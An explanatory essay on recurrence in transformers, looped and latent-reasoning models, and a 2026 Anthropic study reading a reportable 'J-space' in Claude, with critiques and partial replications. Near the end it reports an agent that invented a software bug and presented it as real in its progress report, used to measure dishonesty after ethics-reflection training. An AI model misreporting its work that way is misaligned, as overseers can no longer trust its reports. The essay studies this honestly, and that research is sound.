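If each update to a number depends on the previous result and takes four blocks, a 64-block transformer can make at most 16 updates in one forward pass. A recurrent network could go on indefinitely, because it would carry the latest number back to the start of its processing each time. The transformer could do the same if it wrote each number down, since a written number enters at the first block and leaves all 64 available for the next update.

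Some hidden variables can be tracked with shortcuts. If someone hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups 16 times, a network can combine consecutive swaps in pairs, all in parallel, and then pair up the results until one rearrangement is left, which takes four rounds. The digit rule has no shortcut that takes so little computation, because combining two updates in advance means working out the outcome for all 100 possible starting numbers.

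The limit therefore applies to self-models that need many dependent updates and are never written out as text. One example is a running estimate of the model's own confidence, where each word's estimate is computed from the previous one. Simpler self-models can be recomputed at each position. For example, a model can read the cache to work out that it is the assistant, or that it had been about to name a certain food. Some chat models distinguish their own messages from other text after a single transformer block.

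*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the study of Claude that Dehaene and Naccache discuss, points out that a feedforward network can imitate any recurrent network for as many steps as it has layers, because a recurrent network is the special case in which every layer has the same weights.

Nor does a loop guarantee a self-model. Xie's food-gathering agent was recurrent, and it still ignored the modules that predicted its own internal states.

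### Transformers that loop

Some researchers have added the missing loop, mainly to let models reason for longer without writing. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model that runs the same group of layers repeatedly before it produces each token:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The model's first layers turn the text into vectors. A core block then repeatedly updates a state that starts as random noise, and the last layers convert the final state into next-token probabilities. The core has only four layers, but running it 32 times brings the total depth to 132 layers. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with the number of rounds, in some cases until the model was using as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter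 model.

This design weakens the argument from missing recurrence. A feedforward network with 32 copies of the core block would compute exactly the same thing as 32 rounds of the loop. A deep enough network without loops could therefore represent anything that the looped model represents about itself in those rounds. The loop does allow the number of rounds to change without new weights.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that removes the depth limit. During reasoning, the model feeds its whole final internal vector back to the first block as the next input embedding, instead of sampling a token, which would carry far less information. With this method, called Coconut, GPT-2 solved 97.0% of problems in a logic task that requires planning, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in words. It did worse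 on grade-school mathematics, solving 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

Later looped models are larger and better trained. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Dory1.0-4B, cited in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), is among the newest. DiscoLoop, a 2026 design cited in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), loops word embeddings and continuous states together.

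More rounds of recurrence do not necessarily produce readable intermediate reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang et al., 2025) looked for intermediate results of arithmetic problems inside Geiping's model and found limited evidence of them. Adding rounds improved the model's performance only slightly, and it still did much worse than models that write out their reasoning.

These scores measure reasoning, so they don't show whether looping helps a model tell its own output from other text. Coconut's continuous vectors would be useful to study because, unlike tokens, users can't type them, so in normal use they would be reliable evidence that the model had produced them. A looped model also allows a cleaner test of recurrence than a comparison between architectures, because researchers could run the same weights for 4, 8 and 32 rounds and measure whether the model gets better at detecting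 a prefill.

### Reading what Claude is ready to say

In the July 2026 study, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for internal representations that Claude could put into words if asked. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect what the model says, now or later. For each layer *ℓ* they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{word scores} \approx W_U\, J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

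The derivative measures how much a change in the state *h* at position *t* affects the final layer's state at the same or a later position *t′*. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts removes effects that occur in only one context. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then converts the result into a score for each token. This gives every token a direction in the residual stream, and moving the state along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point.

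Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the vectors that such small combinations can form. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations and carries meaningful content only from about a third of the way through the network onward.

Part of that content is reasoning the model does not write. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers as it wrote the word "crookedly". Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the same way. The value 21 reached the top of the readout first, about 70% of the way through the network, followed by 42 and then 49. The layers served as time steps, as Dehaene and Naccache suggest they can.

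### Swapping a thought

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers swapped one concept for another and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although neither animal was named in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

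Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"). This suggests that the model first computes the animal and then its number of legs, and that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain some of the answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the outside part changed 28%. When they held the J-space fixed while swapping the outside part, only 6% changed, so most of the outside part's effect also passed through the J-space.

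Other abilities do not rely on the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Completely suppressing the most active J-space directions brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly reduced performance on tests of sentiment and simple factual knowledge. Performance on mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. Preliminary results in Dehaene and Naccache's commentary suggest that the J-space also helps carry information over time. In sequences where the first word determined the last, suppressing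 the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when other words came between them, but not when the two were adjacent.

### Is it a workspace?

The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace that Dehaene and Naccache helped to describe in the brain. In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse in this comparison. They find strong evidence that the model has a privileged set of representations it can report and reason with. They are less sure that the set forms a unified stream, because different representations might become accessible through unrelated mechanisms. A workspace in the traditional sense would also have to connect specialised modules, and the study does not show that the J-space does this.

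A more hostile critic, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, objects that the method starts from reportability and then treats reportable content as a sign of conscious access. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he argues that this makes the theory untestable, since its predictions and evidence both come from what the model can report. He also cites an outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, middle and late layers that the study shows for Sonnet 4.5, though it was not an exact replication.

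The first objection is serious for any inference to consciousness but much less damaging to the functional claim. A method that looks for words the model is ready to say does not guarantee that changing "spider" will change the number of legs the model gives, or that changing "Spanish" will alter one task and leave another untouched. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

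In his part of the commentary, Nanda reports that he and his colleagues partially replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B. They confirmed what he considers the core claims, including that swaps weakly affect what the model reports. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those results don't show that Qwen reasons through the intermediate step. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the representations exist, but the details may not carry over to other models.

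### From a workspace to a self-model

A place to hold thoughts does not by itself amount to a self-model. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model too, where it showed no preference for the assistant's point of view. There is a similar hint in Qwen 3.6 27B, which has at least some of this structure but lacks the self-index by Li and colleagues' measure.

Post-training changes whose reactions appear in the model's readout. When a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says that the pain is gone, the post-trained model's readout shows "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model is still processing the message. The base model's readout shows "pain" and "feels". The words "unsafe" and "dangerous" reflect the assistant's assessment of the user's situation, so they concern the world more than the self.

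Other experiments come closer to self-monitoring. When the post-trained model played a character other than Claude, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the start of its turn, but not in the base model. When the researchers prefilled an answer that went against a preference the model had expressed earlier, "BUT" appeared right after the choice. "BUT" was much weaker when the prefilled answer was a factual error or misstated somebody else's preference.

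In the third experiment, the researchers told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. Both versions usually failed to avoid thinking about it, and their copied text was identical.

| Word in the readout after "don't think about it" | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% of trials |
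| "damn" | 30% of trials | 82% of trials |

Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The model may be detecting its own failure to suppress the concept, which it could not have learned by rereading the text because the text showed no sign of it. But the researchers acknowledge that the instruction to suppress the concept might be enough to produce these words. Comparing trials in which suppression succeeded with trials in which it failed would help distinguish these explanations.

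A self-model also has to influence what the system does next, and the evidence for this is weaker. When its answer was prefilled with a choice it did not prefer, the model argued for that choice in 88% of cases, even though "BUT" appeared in its readout. The signal might have unmeasured effects, but it did not lead the model to correct the answer.

A training experiment gives better evidence that representations of this kind can guide behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the situation. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, where 0 is a full admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly"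 and "truth" had become more active in its J-space, and removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. These concepts concern how to act rather than the model's own state, but a self-model in the same format could plausibly influence behaviour by the same route, without any recurrent connection.
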